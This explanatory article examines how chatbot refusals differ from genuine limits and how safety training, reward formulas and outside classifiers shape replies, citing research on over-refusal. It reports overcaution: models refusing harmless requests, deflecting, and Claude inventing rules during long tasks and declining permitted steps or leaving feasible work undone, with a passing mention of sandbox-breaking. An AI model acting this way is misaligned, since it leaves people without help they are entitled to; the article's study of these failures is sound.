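# Whether safety guardrails limit what a language model can say, and how to tell a refusal from a genuine limit

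## What is the difference between declining to answer and being unable to?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around one. The companies that make chatbots train the models to turn down certain requests and add further checks outside the model. These measures are usually called guardrails. A chatbot may also fail to answer because the fact is newer than its training data, the task is too hard, or the product has no way to draw a picture. Unlike guardrails, these limits usually don't come from a decision about what the chatbot should say, but the user may see the same message in both cases, "I can't help with that."

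Suppose someone pastes a link to a newspaper article into a chatbot, asks for the text, and gets the reply "I can't help with that." Training may have taught the model not to reproduce copyrighted articles. The company that runs the chatbot may have instructed it to discuss only the company's own products. A separate filter may have blocked the reply. Or the chatbot may be unable to open web pages, and the article may be too recent or too obscure to have been in the model's training data. The link may also lead nowhere because the article doesn't exist. "Can't" fits all of these cases because it can mean lacking either the ability or the permission to do something.

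### How a chat model is made, and what surrounds it

Developers make a chat model in stages, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review of the field, lists as pre-training, fine-tuning, system integration, deployment and updates after deployment. In pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, most of it from the internet, and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the right continuation a little more likely. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The model gains its knowledge of subjects such as George Orwell or algebra through these adjustments, because that knowledge helps it predict text about them, and not because developers enter facts one at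 a time.

After pre-training alone, a model continues text and does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, first on example requests paired with good replies, and then on ratings in which people or other programs mark which of several replies is better. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) traces refusals to fine-tuning, where some example requests are paired with replies that decline, and the model learns to produce similar replies. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that makes a model decline or soften some answers.

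Models learn to say "I don't know" through training, just as they learn to refuse. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that withhold answers, describes one group of researchers who replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and then trained the model on the result. Because training produces both kinds of reply, knowing that a reply was trained doesn't show whether the model is declining to answer or unable to.

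Several other parts sit between the finished model and the user. A system prompt gives the model instructions from the developer or operator before it reads the user's message. A safety classifier is a separate program that reads a request or a reply and can block it. Tools, such as web search, a calculator or an image generator, supply what the model lacks on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. Many recent systems also generate intermediate steps before the final answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. When a user gets no answer, the model or any of these other parts may be the reason.

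### Refusal, genuine limit and abstention

A *non-answer* is a reply that lacks what the user asked for, whatever the cause. A *refusal* is a non-answer that a chatbot gives because answering would be wrong by the standards set in its training or rules, although the model could answer. A *genuine limit* is a lack of the knowledge, skill, information or tool needed to answer. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge.

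Refusal and abstention are behaviors, while a genuine limit is a condition that can lead a chatbot to behave in several ways. A model that lacks a needed fact may abstain, invent an answer, or answer an easier question without saying so. Abstention is the most convenient of these for the user, but it is not automatic, and models can also abstain when they shouldn't. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which training on examples of withheld answers made models too conservative, so that they wrongly declined more questions.

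Researchers do not use the terms "abstention" and "refusal" consistently. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, including a refusal on grounds of harm. Von Recum and colleagues call everything a refusal, including statements of inability such as "I cannot draw pictures". The broad usage is reasonable because the behaviours look similar from the outside, but it hides their causes, as Wen and colleagues' formal version shows. For a question *x* and a draft reply *y*, *a*(*x*) is how answerable the question is, *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's confidence in the reply, and *h* is how well the question and reply agree with human values. Each runs from 0 to 1. If any of them is 0, the system withholds the answer completely; if all are 1, it answers; in between, it withholds part of the answer by a rule that the designer chooses. This is an idealised design, not a description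 of how existing chatbots work. Its output is a single number for how much to withhold. An unanswerable question, a model that does not know the answer and a harmful request all give the same number, so nobody can tell the cause from it.

Other researchers look for the cause inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety as distinct types. However, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals behind Wen and colleagues' three grounds partly overlap in two small models.

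### Three senses of "can"

The definition of refusal contains the clause "although the model could answer", and that "could" needs some care. Someone who asks whether a model can say a thing may have any of these in mind:

- **Stored.** The information or skill is in the model's parameters.
- **Reachable.** Some ordinary prompt, a plain question of the kind that a person would ask without trying to trick the system, brings it out of the model.
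- **Delivered.** This model, in this product, with its system prompt, filters and tools, will say it.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving capabilities from one model to another, counts a capability as present when a model's average score over many questions and wordings stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of phrasing. The average matters because one failed attempt does not show that a model lacks a skill, and one success may be luck. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through more training. Steering means altering the model's internal activity while it runs, which a chat user cannot do, so a model may have a latent capability that the user cannot bring out.

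Without tools, a model can deliver only what it can reach, and it can reach only what it has stored. With tools, it can also deliver information it hasn't stored. The table compares an example from von Recum and colleagues, an algebra tutor instructed to give hints and never the full solution, with a question about last week's football.

| "Can" in the sense of | Full solution, from the algebra tutor | Last week's score, no web search | Last week's score, with web search |
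|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Yes | No | No |
| Reachable | Yes, without the tutor's instructions | No | No, from the model alone |
| Delivered | No | No | Yes |

Whether guardrails limit what a model can say depends on what "can say" means. If it means what the model delivers to users, guardrails clearly limit it, since that is their purpose. A system prompt or an outside filter limits the model only in this sense. It doesn't change the model itself, so the tutor is exactly as good at algebra as the same model in another product.

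Safety training is a harder case because it changes the model itself, and so affects every product that uses it. It limits what users can get from the model, but it blocks particular requests and rarely a whole subject. In the sample replies that von Recum and colleagues give, the assistant answers a question about whether the Ebola virus falls under a United States programme for regulating dangerous pathogens, but declines to explain how to create a dangerous virus. A user who concluded from the second reply that the model "can't talk about viruses" would be wrong, since it had answered the question about Ebola.

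A guardrail need not limit what a model has stored. When a model declines to print a song's lyrics, the refusal does not show whether it has stored them word for word. However, developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or try to remove it afterwards, and where they succeed, the safety measure creates a genuine limit.

Many arguments about chatbots come from confusing these senses. One person says a model can't discuss a topic because its maker censors it. Another replies that it can, because the topic appears throughout the training data. Both may be right, the first about what the product outputs and the second about what the model stores.

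### Two attempts to sort the non-answers

Von Recum and colleagues made the most detailed published attempt to separate "cannot" from "should not". They collected refusals from public datasets of the kind developers use for fine-tuning, and arrived at 16 categories. More than half of the refusals came from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Six of the categories are reasons a model should not answer, and eight are reasons it cannot. The other two cover replies that comply and an exception for tasks such as translating text that the user supplied.

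| Side | Reason | A request that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Developer's instructions | The full text of a book, from a library assistant told not to give it |
| Should not | Law | Tips for getting away with shoplifting |
| Should not | Hazardous information | How to create a dangerous virus |
| Should not | Intellectual property | The lyrics of a song |
| Should not | Privacy | A mayor's personal phone number |
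| Should not | Explicit or offensive content | A sexually explicit story |
| Cannot | Modality | A drawing of a cat, from a text-only model |
| Cannot | Skill | 987654 multiplied by 123456 |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | The winner of the 2025 World Series |
| Cannot | Unknown to anyone | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes |
| Cannot | Gap in the training data | The exact model number of a certain 2016 laptop |
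| Cannot | Missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location given |
| Cannot | No personal identity | The assistant's favourite colour |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | The date of the unicorn invasion |

For four of the six "should not" reasons, the sample replies include the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't help with that." The sample replies on the "cannot" side name what is missing. Real chatbots do not keep to this pattern, so a reader can't assume that an unexplained "can't" reflects a rule or that an explained one reflects something the model lacks. Von Recum and colleagues' own annotation exercise shows how hard this makes it to tell the two apart.

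The main dataset from von Recum and colleagues has 8,650 pairs of request and reply. GPT-4o proposed a label for each, and one of eight people checked it. For a smaller set of 501, four people labelled every item without seeing one another's choices or GPT-4o's. Agreement between each person and the majority ran from about 0.50 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four chose the same single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more different categories between them. The researchers had picked these items for variety, which made them harder than average. Many of the disagreements were also between two types of inability, such as a knowledge cutoff and a gap in the training data, or between two types of refusal, so agreement on whether a reply meant "cannot" or "should not" was probably better than the figures suggest. Still, the researchers attribute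 much of the disagreement to replies that gave no clear reason. An ordinary user would face the same problem, usually without the list of definitions the annotators had.

The labels have a deeper problem that more annotators would not fix, which is that people assigned them just by reading text. Nobody checked whether the model that said it "could not" multiply two numbers would have got the product right, or whether the model that withheld the lyrics could have reproduced them. If a reply gives the wrong reason for not answering, the label will normally repeat the mistake.

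The other taxonomy starts from the request. Brahman and colleagues (2024), working partly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), asked which requests a model should not simply comply with. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), Ai2's summary of the work, lists unsafe requests alongside four other groups. Incomplete requests rest on a false assumption or leave out something essential. Unsupported requests include those about events outside the period that the training data cover. Indeterminate requests have no single right answer, and humanizing requests treat the model as a person. The right response depends on the group, and ranges from a flat refusal to an admission of inability to an answer with a disclaimer.

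Much of this matches the "cannot" half of the table above, but the aim is different, and it brought out another kind of failure. When Ai2's researchers asked GPT-4 for a diagram of the human nervous system, it wrote a description and did not mention that it had drawn nothing. This was a genuine limit, even though the reply never said "can't". Von Recum and colleagues deliberately exclude replies that fail to deliver without openly declining, because they consider these malfunctions, not refusals. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out the cases that users are most likely to miss. Ai2 reports that leading models of the time complied directly with as many as 30% of the requests in the incomplete and unsupported groups, often by guessing what the user meant. The models are from 2024 and the rates will have changed since, but this type of failure still occurs.

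Ai2's researchers also built a set of harmless requests that resemble bad ones, such as how to break into the car detailing business, to catch models that refuse too much. Their scheme sets out how a model should treat each class of request, but it doesn't provide a way to diagnose a reply the model has already given. For a user who gets an unexplained "I can't", the class of the request is only a clue to the cause.

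Neither scheme has a category for answers blocked by something outside the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from a test that sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 2% of the 3,200 attempts, an error message indicated that a safety filter had stopped the request. The researchers left these out of their classification because there was no reply to classify. In 77% of attempts, the model replied without complying. GPT-5.5, which had matched human labels about 94% of the time in a check, sorted those replies by the reason they gave. Ethical reasons accounted for 70%, the provider's rules for 6% and inability for 1%, while the remaining 23% gave no reason. The unexplained refusals came largely from three older models, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These results suggest that recent models seldom give inability as the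 reason for refusing openly harmful requests. The study did not test harmless or borderline requests, where a user is more likely to be puzzled by the response.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a chatbot's reply that, as an AI, it has no favourite colour. Von Recum and colleagues classify this as "cannot", and Li and colleagues count appeals to a lack of personhood as claims of incapacity. Wen and colleagues put requests for personal opinions under human values, alongside safety and privacy. Ai2 says it depends on the product, since a company that sells role-playing characters wants them to have favourite colours. Any chat model can produce the word "blue", so if having a favourite colour means naming one in conversation, the reply is a trained convention. If it means having a preference, the lack may be genuine. Wen and colleagues seem to be right as far as what a chatbot can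 write is concerned.

### Hard cases

In most cases, we can tell a refusal from a genuine limit by asking what change would have produced an answer. If removing the rule alone would have been enough, the model was refusing. It faced a genuine limit if it would have answered once given a fact, skill or tool it lacked. Four kinds of case are harder to classify this way.

A request can be both harmful and beyond the model's ability. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of asking a text-only model for an explicit image. The model would still produce no image if the rule were lifted, or if it gained an image generator but kept the rule. They conclude that no list of categories can be both intuitive and mutually exclusive, so they let annotators assign more than one label, and about a quarter of the items in the large dataset received two. Under the strict definition given earlier, this non-answer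 is not a refusal, because the model could not have complied. The distinction matters because a reply that cites only the content policy suggests to the user that the model could have made the image. Similarly, when a model declines to explain how to build something dangerous, the reply is evidence about its training but not that it knows how. The ability has to be established separately. In the image example, this is easy to do with a harmless request of the same kind, such as a drawing of a cat. If the model cannot produce that either, the limit is real.

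Some questions can't be answered as asked because they rest on a false premise. Ai2's example is "When did George Orwell write 'Tom Sawyer'?" Llama-2 7B chat answered as if he had written it, when it should have pointed out that he did not. Von Recum and colleagues count such corrections as "cannot", and Wen and colleagues list refuting the question among the ways of abstaining. Neither label fits well. The correction is literally a non-answer, because the user asked for a date and got none. But no rule prevents the model from answering, and it isn't missing any information. More knowledge would only make the correction more confident. The fault is in the question, so these cases deserve a category outside both refusal and genuine limit. The chatbot can also be wrong about the premise. A model whose training data end in spring may "correct" a user who asks about an event of the following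 summer, and the apparent flaw in the question is then a gap in the model's information.

Von Recum and colleagues classify predictions of the future somewhat inconsistently. Their category descriptions put events that have not yet happened under information unknown to anyone, but their worked examples put the weather in 2050 under knowledge cutoff, beside the 2025 World Series. A web search can find who won a game played after the training data ended, but no tool can find the weather on a given day in 2050, because nobody knows it yet. Still, "I cannot predict the future" is often a poor reply, because the user may have wanted an estimate. A model trained on a lot of climate information can say what a July in Madrid is likely to be like in mid-century, with a range. If it offers no estimate, the reason may be a trained habit of caution or too literal a reading of the question, since it doesn't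 need to know the exact outcome to give one. So the thought experiment should start by settling what would count as an answer.

A model asked whether two common medicines are safe to take together might reply with five sentences, three of which recommend seeing a doctor. Wen and colleagues treat withholding as a matter of degree, and one of their five types of wording is a cautious answer with a disclaimer, which a model gives when it perceives a risk. Von Recum and colleagues would not count this reply as a refusal, since it never openly declines. Li and colleagues would classify it as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based on how much of the requested content it delivers, ignoring what the model says about its own willingness. Their approach is the most useful because the length and tone of a reply are poor guides to its content.

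The hedge can have either kind of cause, and often has both. Some of it may mark a genuine limit, because the answer depends on the person's kidneys, age and other prescriptions, which the chatbot doesn't know. In this sort of hedge, the chatbot names the specific fact it is missing and says how that fact would change the answer. The rest may come from training that rewarded caution. That sort tends to be general, and would read the same under a question about any other pair of medicines. If a reader strikes out every such sentence and nothing remains about the two medicines, the reply was a non-answer, however long it was. Developers differ on how much of this caution they want, and at least one, Claude's maker Anthropic, says publicly that it wants little. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the behaviour Anthropic is training for, rejects help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt"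 kind and asks for information that fits the person's situation instead of advice shaped by fear of liability. Anthropic adds that the model's behaviour may not always match the document.

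## How does safety training change what a model says?

Safety training changes how likely a model is to give each possible reply. Developers who don't want a model to help with counterfeiting rarely try to find and delete the knowledge of counterfeiting in its parameters. Instead, they train the model to be more likely to refuse such requests and less likely to give the advice. The main change since 2022 has been in what the training targets. Early methods taught models when to refuse, while the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 scores the model's output.

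### Example refusals

The first method of safety training was imitation. Developers mix polite refusals of harmful requests into a larger set of ordinary requests with helpful replies, and fine-tune the model on the combined set. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example replies, the training program computes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token coming next. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the total smaller. This makes "I'm sorry" a likely opening after a request for counterfeiting advice, just as pre-training made "Paris" a likely continuation of "the capital of France is".

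Safety training needs few examples to change what a model says. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a training set with about 5% refusals often produced safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. They repeated the method on three small open models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but rejection rates also passed 20% on harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

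### Human ratings and the reward formula

Imitation shows the model one good reply per request but not how much worse the alternatives are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds that information. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which of several replies people would prefer. The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model toward the kinds of replies that score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes imitation followed by reinforcement as the typical sequence in modern safety training, so newer methods mostly change what goes into these two stages.

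A model that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to request *x*, π(*y*|*x*) for the same probability after training, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward. Training then looks for the π that maximises

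average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × *D*(π, π₀)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] over replies from the new model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model favours replies that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

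The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, let π\* be the right-hand side. The objective then equals β log *Z* − β × *D*(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a model, before training, answers a question 60% of the time, refuses 1% of the time, and does something else the other 39%, such as changing the subject. The reward model then scores refusals 6β higher than any other response.

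| Reply | Before | Multiply by | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 60% | 1 | about 12% |
| Refusal | 1% | exp(6), about 403 | about 80% |
| Everything else | 39% | 1 | about 8% |

The answer is now unlikely but still possible. Doubling the reward gap to 12β would reduce its probability to about 1 in 2,700, and no finite gap would reduce it to zero. The answer also keeps its old proportion to other replies that the reward didn't distinguish from it. The formula can't add replies that the starting model could never produce. If the starting model almost never produces a certain fact, a modest reward leaves it rare, which is one reason why rewarding correct answers is a poor way to teach a model things it doesn't know.

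Real training only approximates this formula. It runs for a limited number of steps and may stop well short of the ideal solution. The reward model only estimates human judgement, and the chat model can learn to exploit its errors. Many systems also don't draw replies in proportion to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most likely next token, a reply with a 12% probability might never appear. Most importantly, the formula treats each request separately, so rewarding a refusal of one request has no effect on any other. A real model uses the same parameters for all requests, which causes much of the trouble with safety training.

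### Written principles and reasoning over a policy

Human ratings are slow to collect and leave the rule implicit. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against a list of written principles and its verdicts replace much of the human rating. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) divided a safety policy into separate clauses and scored replies on each, which gave the developer finer control. In both cases the principles shape the model through the scores, so the finished model doesn't need to have the policy text in its prompt or be able to recite it.

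OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the safety policy itself. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers attach the relevant policy to a request, instruct the model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the request and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. After this training, the model can work through the policy from memory before it replies.

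Under the policy, the model still either complied or refused, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks material. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other had slightly more suspicious wording, and o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model was wrong either to answer the first request or to refuse the second, depending on whether the information was dangerous.

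### Safe completions

OpenAI's answer to this was what it calls safe completions, the method that Yuan and colleagues, all at the company, introduced with GPT-5. In the imitation stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, one grader scores how well the reply keeps to the safety policy, *s*, and another scores how helpful it is, *h*. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

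*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed but clearly dangerous reply has *s* = 0, so it scores 0 however useful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" may have *s* = 1, but with *h* = 0.1 it scores only 0.1. A general overview with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 scores 0.6. These numbers are invented, but if training followed the formula above with β = 0.1, the difference of 0.5 would multiply the odds of the overview relative to the bare refusal by exp(5), or about 148.

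OpenAI changed the policy behind *s* as well. The old policy ruled out requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the reply would make it materially easier to do harm. A question about how car thieves work can therefore get a broad account of well-known methods, while a user who says they intend to hurt someone gets a refusal even if the information is general.

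To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious prompts. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method. In that pair, the version trained with the new method was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

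A reply could score higher on helpfulness without answering the request. Among safe replies, the grading scale gave 1 point to a hard refusal, 2 to safety information that did nothing for the task, 3 to a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 to a full answer. The largest gain in the controlled test, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts, where the model mostly offered warnings and alternatives. Those replies may well be better than a bare refusal, but many are still refusals in the sense used here.

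*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes a similar shift in industry practice, from hard refusals to graduated replies for requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. The survey of earlier work in *ALTSTEER* (2026) finds the same shift in research. Models still refuse some requests, and training for safe completions still begins with the older techniques of imitation and a written policy.

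Training can also limit an ability itself. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic said in November that changes to the training of its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models limit certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. The company added that this should not affect ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. A user who runs into such a limit might get weaker work instead of the refusal that another kind of safety training would have produced.

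### Why harmless requests get refused

Lu and colleagues measured how refusals spread from one request to another. When a training step makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request *x*, the probability that it refuses another request *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to *K*(*x*′, *x*), a measure of how far training on the two requests moves the model's parameters in the same direction. *K* was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, and it stayed high throughout training.

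They tracked the effect in their smallest model with a harmful question about "terminating people I don't like", a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company, and a request to describe how a hurricane forms. During training, the probability of a refusal rose together for the first two. Even for the hurricane request, it reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training. To address this, they add a stage before any refusal training that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts that resemble them. They report that this reduces false refusals and keeps the safety gains.

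The wording of the training examples matters too. Most example refusals consist of a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the effects of these two parts. They took four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained, and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They used the same harmful requests each time but varied the replies, which contained only the statement, only the rationale, or the statement followed by the rationale.

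They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and OKTest, that share words with harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that two of the models answered.

| Model | Training replies | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
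| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and rationale | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement only | 56% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | Rationale only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |

Llama answered 71% of the harmless XSTest questions when trained without the stock sentence, up from 39% with it. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the version trained with the sentence apologised and warned about safety, while the version trained on rationales alone gave the steps. Kim and Kim call the two versions comparably safe, which is fair for AdvBench and four further tests with adversarial wording. On MaliciousInstruct, however, the rationale-only models answered a few more harmful requests (6%, compared with 2% or less).

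Part of the effect comes from repetition rather than from refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest questions, barely more than with the apology. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal raised the figure to 55%, and moving the refusal to the end of the reply raised it to 60%. A fixed opening seems to give the model an easy pattern to learn, which is to respond to a dangerous-sounding word with the stock phrase and largely ignore the rest of the request.

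Kim and Kim checked this by adding the statement only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or more when they chose a different word. For harmless "money" questions, the share fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% under every other choice, so something besides the keyword contributed to the drop.

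More specific explanations helped further, with Llama answering 80% of the XSTest questions when the explanation named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior." These results come from small models trained by imitation, with a few hundred safety examples. Commercial models then go through long reinforcement training, and the size of the effect there is unknown.

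### How often it happens now

Simple false refusals are rare in the newest commercial models, at least by their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic had placed its predecessor, Opus 5, among the recent models with the lowest rates. These summaries don't include figures, but a LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, quotes the share of harmless requests refused by three models from 2025: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's false refusals mainly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

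Progress isn't uniform. Anthropic found that, on security-related tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. None of these figures covers the whole product, because separate safety classifiers also raise false alarms. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

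Differences in both the models and the questions contribute to the gap between a rate of 0.23% and the 20% or more that Lu and colleagues found. XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts that researchers chose because they resemble unsafe ones. Any such set will produce more false refusals than a sample of plain questions, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

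Pattison and colleagues changed the requests in another way and got a far higher figure. They tested whether models would help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule the employer changed retroactively. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 cases, including a control group in which the rule was fair. Automated checks removed any case where a reasonable person could defend the bad rule. Pattison and colleagues then sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.4 classify the replies.

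The models gave usable help in 24.6% of 19,430 replies to requests to evade bad rules. In the rest, they either refused or did what the researchers call deflection, offering sympathy, general information or legal channels without helping with the request itself. They helped with 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules, so the quality of the rule made some difference. The rate of help with bad rules ranged from 7.7% for a small version of GPT-5.4 to 58% for Grok 4, which also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

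Pattison and colleagues call this blind refusal, meaning refusal without regard to whether the rule is defensible. The name fits less well when the models discussed what was wrong with the rule, which they did in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, often declining anyway. In those refusals, the models seem to have recognised the problem but not acted on it, which agrees with work the researchers cite in which models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The true share is probably below 57.5%, because human checks found that GPT-5.4 classified too many replies as containing such discussion.

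Not every refusal was about the rule. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of the unhelpful replies as citing an independent harm, such as legal exposure or physical danger, though it overcounted these too. In the cases that needed no dangerous knowledge, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time, which is the better figure for refusals with no obvious safety reason.

How serious these refusals are depends on what a chatbot should do with a story it can't check, since anyone can describe a rule as unjust. Pattison and colleagues wrote the cases so that a careful reader could tell from the message alone that the rule was bad, but the message could still be false. This hardly matters when the stakes are low, as with a housing association's absurd rule about a fence, because little harm follows if the user is exaggerating. It matters more when the rule protects other people. Either way, these are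 refusals rather than genuine limits, because models that helped one user around a rule and declined to help another generally had the practical knowledge to help both.

### Effects short of refusal

Safe-completion training now rewards a partial answer or a good alternative, so it makes deflection more common by design. Hedging probably has a similar origin. An extra warning barely lowers a helpfulness score and may raise a safety score, so multiplying the two scores would favour adding a warning whenever the reply's safety was in doubt. Kim and Kim found enough partial refusals and overly cautious replies to label them separately, as pseudo-compliance, and did not count them as answers.

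Training also affects what a model does before it answers. Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did, for instance by asking what something is for before starting to make it. The question delays the answer but may improve it. Training can also change an answer's tone without changing its content. Anthropic tracks "wet blanket" responses separately from over-refusal in its assessment of Sonnet 5, and such a response could still contain all the facts the user requested.

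Caution can lead a model to leave long tasks unfinished. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some recent complaints to over-caution. According to the company's explanation in the iXBT article, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself during extended work and follows them so strictly that it declines steps it is allowed to take. Anthropic says it also saw this in its own work, including with models that had not received the latest training changes. This is a company's account of its own product, and it does not establish whether safety training is the cause.

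Anthropic found a similar problem in its tests of Mythos 5.2, which stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work undone in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software that manages the model's work reduced early stops, so at least some of them were not due to a lack of ability.

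### The case for caution and its cost

An unnecessary refusal usually wastes some of one person's time. Giving the wrong person a detailed answer about biological weapons could lead to many deaths, and the developer can't take the answer back. Most high-risk biology questions could also come from an honest researcher, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so a model that refuses only when there are clear signs of bad intent will miss the dangerous cases. Too little caution also does harm in more ordinary conversations. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also some decline in how they handled discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed that decline by changing the system prompt.

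The benefits of refusing have to be weighed against the number of people who ask for something harmless and don't get it. Pattison and colleagues describe a less obvious harm. People used public forums to share ways around absurd rules, and others could find that advice later. If people now ask chatbots in private and the chatbots decline, the advice becomes harder for everyone to find, including those who never use a chatbot.

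Some trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones seems unavoidable. Pattison and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a benchmark of 80,000 prompts on which the safer of 32 models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But a correlation across existing models doesn't mean the trade-off is fixed. Kim and Kim nearly doubled one model's answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with a small loss of safety, and safe completions improved helpfulness without a general loss of safety. Better training can evidently improve both, up to a limit that nobody has found. Claude Opus 5.5 still shows the trade-off in security work. Tested without the extra safeguards of the finished product, it helped with harmless and dual-use tasks more often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, and it refused malicious ones least often.

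## What is blocked outside the model, and can the user see it?

Opus 5.5 is released with safety classifiers around it that can block a request the model would have answered. A company that builds a product on the model can use the system prompt to narrow what it will discuss, and a provider can pass a request to a different model. All three decisions come from outside the model. How much of this the user can see depends on the mechanism and on whose app they are using.

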